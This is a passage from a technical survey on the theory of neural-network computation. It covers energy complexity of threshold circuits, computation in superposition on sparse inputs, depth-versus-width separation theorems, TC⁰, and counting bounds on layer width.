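For threshold gates, some increase in activity is unavoidable. If two of a million features are active, there are 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, and a layer that computes universal AND needs a different state for each because each pair makes a different AND true. A thousand threshold gates have only about 4 × 10¹⁰ states with at most four active gates, so at least five must be active on some inputs, compared with one in the direct solution. This argument applies the entropy bound of Uchizawa and colleagues to superposition. ReLUs can partly avoid the bound because the size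 of an active neuron's output also carries information.

Emulation in superposition therefore uses more activity to save neurons. Uchizawa and colleagues do the opposite, allowing up to 2^H gates to reduce the energy to H + 1. The two theories minimize different resources because firing uses a lot of metabolic energy in the brain, while in an artificial network with dense matrices, a neuron that outputs 0 usually takes as much computation as an active one.

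### Energy on sparse inputs

Energy complexity is the maximum number of active gates over all inputs, but a feature circuit has few active gates only on admissible inputs. If every feature is active, so is every AND gate. When the circuit has low energy on every k-sparse input, we can remove this difference by adding one gate that detects more than k active inputs and turns off all the others. The new circuit has low energy on every input, with one more gate and one more layer.

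The guarded circuit no longer computes the original function on dense inputs, so the exponential lower bound does not apply to it. For N = 10⁶ and a guard that allows at most 100 active bits in x and y together, the direct circuit for disjointness has 1,000,002 gates, depth three and energy at most 50. It is correct on every input within that limit. A circuit that is correct on all inputs, with energy and depth up to 100, needs more than 10²¹ gates, even with weights up to 1,000.

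The proof of the rank inequality still works if x and y each have at most k active bits and the circuit has energy at most e on all such pairs. The term log N improves to log k, since α·x now takes at most 2kw + 1 values. But the matrix has only about N^k/k! rows, so the logarithm of its rank is at most about k·log N. A circuit with at least N gates and energy at least k therefore satisfies the inequality almost automatically. Feature circuits allow as many active gates in each layer as there are active inputs, so the inequality hardly restricts them.

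The bound still restricts circuits whose gates are much less active than their inputs. Uchizawa and Abe cite the result that the disjointness matrix on these inputs has full rank, so its rank equals its number of rows. For N = 10⁶ and k = 1,000, the logarithm of the rank is about 11,400. A circuit with a million gates and weights of −1, 0 and 1 must then have a product of energy and depth of at least about 380. The direct circuit has a product of 2,000.

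The restructuring theorem also applies to sparse inputs, since Uchizawa and colleagues remark that it holds for any finite set of inputs. Its assumption of low entropy always holds on sparse inputs when k is constant, because a circuit cannot have more states than there are admissible inputs. With 1,000 features and at most two active, H is at most 18.9 for every circuit, so the theorem guarantees an equivalent circuit with at most 500,501 gates and energy 19. A lookup table is about the same size and has an energy of only 2, so the theorem is useful only for circuits with far fewer states than admissible inputs, such as the parity circuit, which has only k + 1 states on k-sparse inputs.

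The entropy bound e ≥ H/log₂ s carries over and remains informative because it counts only the states that occur on the chosen inputs. It sets a minimum activity for a narrow layer but gives no useful limit on capacity. Both this bound and the rank inequality depend on width only through its logarithm. Reducing a layer from a million threshold gates to a thousand halves log₂ s, so the lower bound on energy only doubles. A layer can usually accommodate this extra activity, so neither result determines whether n neurons can compute about n features or about n².

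## Depth against width

Uchizawa and colleagues showed how to flatten any threshold circuit with few states to depth three while adding little to its size. Other functions have depth separations, which are theorems proving that a small network of some depth can compute the function but every shallower network needs vastly more neurons. Depth and superposition both reduce the number of neurons needed, so their effects might interact. In the papers below, a network's depth counts its hidden layers plus the output layer, so a depth-2 network has one hidden layer.

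### Three separations

Telgarsky's 2016 depth separation uses functions of one variable. The function t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying t to its own output doubles the number of teeth, so j applications give a sawtooth with 2^j straight pieces from only 2j ReLUs. A network with N ReLUs in L layers has at most about (2N/L)^L pieces, so a shallow network gains pieces much more slowly as ReLUs are added. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the theorem for L² + 2 applications of t, which take on the order of L² layers and ReLUs. For large L, every network with at most L layers and 2^L ReLUs differs from this sawtooth by at least 1/32 on average. Such a network has at most 2^(L²) pieces, a quarter of the sawtooth's 2^(L² + 2).

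In the same year, Eldan and Shamir separated depth 3 from depth 2 using a function of d variables that oscillates with the distance from the origin. A depth-3 network computes it by summing the squares of the variables in its first hidden layer and applying the oscillation in its second. In a depth-2 network, each neuron responds to only one direction, and exponentially many are needed to approximate this function, which is the same in every direction. The result holds for weights of any size, but it uses an unusual input distribution whose density is the squared Fourier transform of the indicator function of a ball.

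In *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026) prove a version for ordinary Gaussian inputs, using the function sin(4π√d·‖x‖²). They show that averaging a neuron over all rotations removes almost all of its high-frequency part, so each neuron can contribute very little to the target. A depth-3 network can approximate the function to a fixed small error with on the order of d^3.5 neurons, while a depth-2 network needs at least on the order of 2^(d/4)/d² if its weights are at most proportional to d. They checked all their theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

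For threshold circuits, the standard hard function is the inner product modulo 2, which is 1 when the number of positions where two N-bit strings both have a 1 is odd. A depth-three circuit can compute it with small weights, using N gates for the ANDs and N + 1 for their parity. Hajnal, Maass and colleagues proved in 1987 that a depth-two circuit with small weights needs exponentially many gates. Chen (2018) reports in *Toward Super-Polynomial Size Lower Bounds for Depth-Two Threshold Circuits* that later work showed the bound still holds when only one of the two levels has small weights.

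The problem is open when both layers can have large weights. In 2018, no one could rule out that depth-two threshold circuits of polynomial size compute everything in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Chen shows that such a circuit is equivalent to an OR of polynomially many circuits with small weights in the first layer. Strong lower bounds are known for each circuit in that OR, but not for the OR.

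### The barrier beyond depth three

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, explain why similar results for deeper ReLU networks are hard to obtain. They start with a network of constant depth k and arbitrary weights that approximates a function with moderate values. They round its inputs to a grid, replace its weights with numbers of polynomially many bits, and carry out its arithmetic in binary with threshold gates. The resulting network has depth 3k + 3, polynomial width and small weights. All its layers except the first and the last two or so form a threshold circuit.

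Suppose that a function has a polynomial-size network of constant depth k', but none of depth k. If a polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth k − 2 could replace the middle layers, the whole network could be reduced to depth k, which contradicts the assumption. The middle layers therefore compute something that polynomial-size threshold circuits can compute in depth 3k' + 1 but not in depth k − 2.

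For k = 4, this would solve the open problem about depth-two circuits with large weights. For k = 5, it would separate depth three from some larger constant depth, which is also an open problem. From k = 6 onwards, the natural-proofs barrier of Razborov and Rudich applies. They showed that most known methods for proving lower bounds would also distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. Threshold circuits of depth four can probably compute pseudorandom functions, so these methods should fail to prove lower bounds against such circuits.

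The barrier applies to ReLU networks with large or small weights, but it requires most inputs to lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. The version for discrete inputs allows any distribution on a grid of polynomial size. This includes distributions on sparse Boolean inputs, so restricting the inputs to sparse ones does not avoid the barrier.

### New results in 2026

Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, avoids the barrier by moving the inputs very far away. For every k ≥ 2, he constructs a function that a network of depth k + 1 computes with width of order d⁴. Every network of depth k and width at most 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24 on this function. This was the first proof of an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the shallower one is at least 3.

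The construction places 2^d small copies of a hard function near the corners of a cube, shifted so that no hyperplane meets more than d copies. Each neuron in the first layer bends along one hyperplane, so w neurons affect at most wd copies. On each remaining copy, the first layer is linear and merges with the next one, so a network with one layer fewer has to handle the previous hard function. The copies have to be exponentially small. Enlarging them so that the function is not too steep moves all the inputs to an exponential distance from the origin, where Vardi and Shamir's theorem does not apply. Safran also separates depth 4 from depth 3 for exact computation on an ordinary cube, where a depth-3 network needs at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in its first layer.

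Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, assign a different prime to each of m Boolean inputs and ask for the exact square root of the product of the primes whose inputs are active. A network of constant width can compute this in m + 1 layers by multiplying in one factor at a time. Krishnan and Mossel prove that n^L is at least of order 2^m for any network of depth L and width n that computes this function. Every output is a sum of products of weights along paths through the network, so the network must have at least as many paths as linearly independent outputs.

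The bound depends on infinitely precise outputs. If only the first polynomially many bits matter, a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute them. Krishnan and Mossel also show that a similar result for Boolean outputs and weights of polynomially many bits, with a depth bound that grows with m, would give an explicit function that no such circuit can compute. For inputs of ±1, *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) separates constant from logarithmic depth for deep quadratic functions, under further assumptions on the network. The proof approximates shallow networks with polynomials.

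### Do the hard functions stay hard on sparse inputs?

Most of the continuous examples become easy when the inputs are Boolean, even without sparsity. A single feature takes only two values, and a straight line passes through any two points, so a sawtooth in one feature is no harder to compute than a linear function.

Applying the sawtooth j times to the scaled number of active features gives the parity of up to 2^j active features. For a million features, this takes 40 ReLUs in 20 layers, while the two-layer circuit takes about a million gates. If at most 16 features are active, it takes 8 ReLUs in four layers and the two-layer circuit takes 16 gates, so sparsity removes nearly all of the advantage of depth.

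Radial functions are even less useful than parity for separating depth from width on sparse Boolean inputs. The squared length of a Boolean vector is the number of active features, so a radial function depends only on that number, and k neurons in one hidden layer compute it exactly on k-sparse inputs, as with parity. The function that Bortolotto and colleagues use is zero on every Boolean input when d is a perfect square. Safran's argument also requires a region around each copy, because a linear function can match any value at a single point.

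Krishnan and Mossel's argument carries over to sparse inputs. By our calculation, n^L must then be at least about m^(k−1)/k! for a network with L hidden layers. But computing a Boolean feature doesn't require infinitely precise outputs.

The inner product modulo 2 is a better candidate because its lower bound depends on the rank of a matrix, not on the form of the inputs. In an example of our own, 2²⁰ features are divided into 16 blocks of 2¹⁶, with exactly one feature active in each block. The active feature's position in its block is a 16-bit number, so the first eight blocks encode a 128-bit string x and the other eight encode a 128-bit string y. The output is the inner product of x and y modulo 2.

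A depth-three circuit needs 257 gates. For each position, one gate tests whether x and y both have a 1 there. It gives weight 1 to every feature in the two relevant blocks whose number has a 1 in that position, and checks that two of these features are active. These tests take 128 gates, and the parity of their outputs takes another 129.

Suppose a depth-two circuit has first-layer weights of −1, 0 and 1. The eight active features that encode x contribute one of 17 values to each gate, so the gate's outputs over all pairs (x, y) form a matrix of rank at most 17. With s gates in the first layer, the output gate's weighted sum, including its threshold, forms a matrix of rank at most 17s + 1. By Forster's theorem, the sign rank of this inner product is at least 2⁶⁴, so s must exceed 10¹⁸. The same bound holds for ReLUs, because the argument depends only on how many values x can contribute.

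Depth can therefore matter a great deal on sparse inputs. In general, depth three takes about k·log₂(m/k) gates here, while depth two with small first-layer weights takes at least on the order of (m/k)^(k/4) gates, up to a factor of k. For constant k, the depth-two bound must be polynomial in m because a lookup table has polynomial size. The separation can exceed every polynomial in m only if k grows with m.

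### Superposition and TC⁰

TC⁰ is the class of functions that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can compute. The conversions between ReLUs and threshold gates described earlier show that constant-depth, polynomial-width ReLU networks with Boolean inputs and a threshold at the output can compute exactly the same functions.

A layer that computes in superposition is still an ordinary ReLU layer, so such networks cannot compute anything outside TC⁰ either. The emulation by Hänni and colleagues doubles the depth of a sparse circuit and reduces its width from m to about m^(2/3). TC⁰ allows any constant depth and any polynomial width, so it does not distinguish the emulation from the original circuit.

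The emulation theorem also covers much less than TC⁰ at constant depth. Its circuits use two-input gates, so after L layers each output depends on at most 2^L features, or eight for L = 3. A threshold gate can depend on all m features at once. Rebuilding it from two-input gates takes at least log₂ m layers, about 20 for a million features, and the intermediate gates would also have to be rarely active. We know of no theorem for compressing general threshold circuits in this way at constant depth.

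### Spreading the wiring over layers

Depth affects the counting bound more directly, because every layer brings its own matrix. For a constant number of bits per weight, the width must be at least of order √(m' log m'/L). For a million ANDs in arbitrary order:

| Layers | Width, 8-bit weights | Width, threshold gates at any precision | Total neurons, 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,520 | 1,295 | 1,520 |
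| 4 | 760 | 620 | 3,040 |
| 16 | 380 | 300 | 6,080 |

The third column extends the earlier count of labelings to several layers. In both cases, quadrupling the number of layers halves the width and doubles the total number of neurons. The number of weights stays at about 2.3 million in the 8-bit case.

ReLU networks with unlimited precision might need less width. Their VC dimension can grow like the number of weights times the depth, so the corresponding lower bound on width falls like 1/L instead of 1/√L. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir's memorization network uses this extra capacity. With L layers, it stores roughly L bits in each weight, and additional layers help mainly by extracting more bits from the same weight.

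Adler and Shavit's construction uses a constant number of layers, so its width does not fall with depth. For the permutation problem, it seems possible to modify the construction so that it does. One set of n neurons would keep the input code while the output code builds up in another. In each of S stages, the network would read only m'/S of the features, write their new codes, remove the noise with thresholds and add the result to the output.

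With codes of r neurons, the average noise at a neuron is then about k·(m'/S)·r²/n², so for constant k a width of order √(m'/S)·log m' should be enough. This width depends on depth in the same way as the counting bound, apart from a logarithmic factor. An arbitrary list of ANDs could be split into stages in the same way. We have checked only the average noise, and a proof would also have to handle rare coincidences and features that appear in many ANDs. Each stage takes at least two layers, so 16 stages would reduce the width to a quarter but require at least 32 layers.

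Memorization networks avoid part of this difficulty because they only have to carry enough information about one example to produce its label, while a network in superposition has to output a code that the next layer can read.

### What every layer has to carry

More layers can hold more wiring, but each layer still has to pass on the current input. If the outputs depend on exactly which k features are active, any two such sets must give different activation vectors. With a bits per activation, this requires

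n·a ≥ log₂ C(m, k),

which is roughly k·log₂(m/k) for small k. For 20 active features out of a million, the exact figure is 338 bits, or 43 neurons with 8-bit activations. With two active features it is 39 bits, or five neurons. If the network has skip connections, the bound applies to everything that passes from the earlier layers to the later ones, not to a single layer.

This floor is low. For a million ANDs with 8-bit weights, the counting bound falls to 43 neurons only at about 1,250 layers. Features need much more width if later layers must read them with a weighted sum. By Vompa's formula, random directions need about 3,100 neurons for 20 active features. That is more than the 1,520 that the counting bound requires for one layer, so extra layers would not make such a network narrower. With two active features, the formula gives about 310 neurons, and the counting bound falls to that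 width at about 24 layers.
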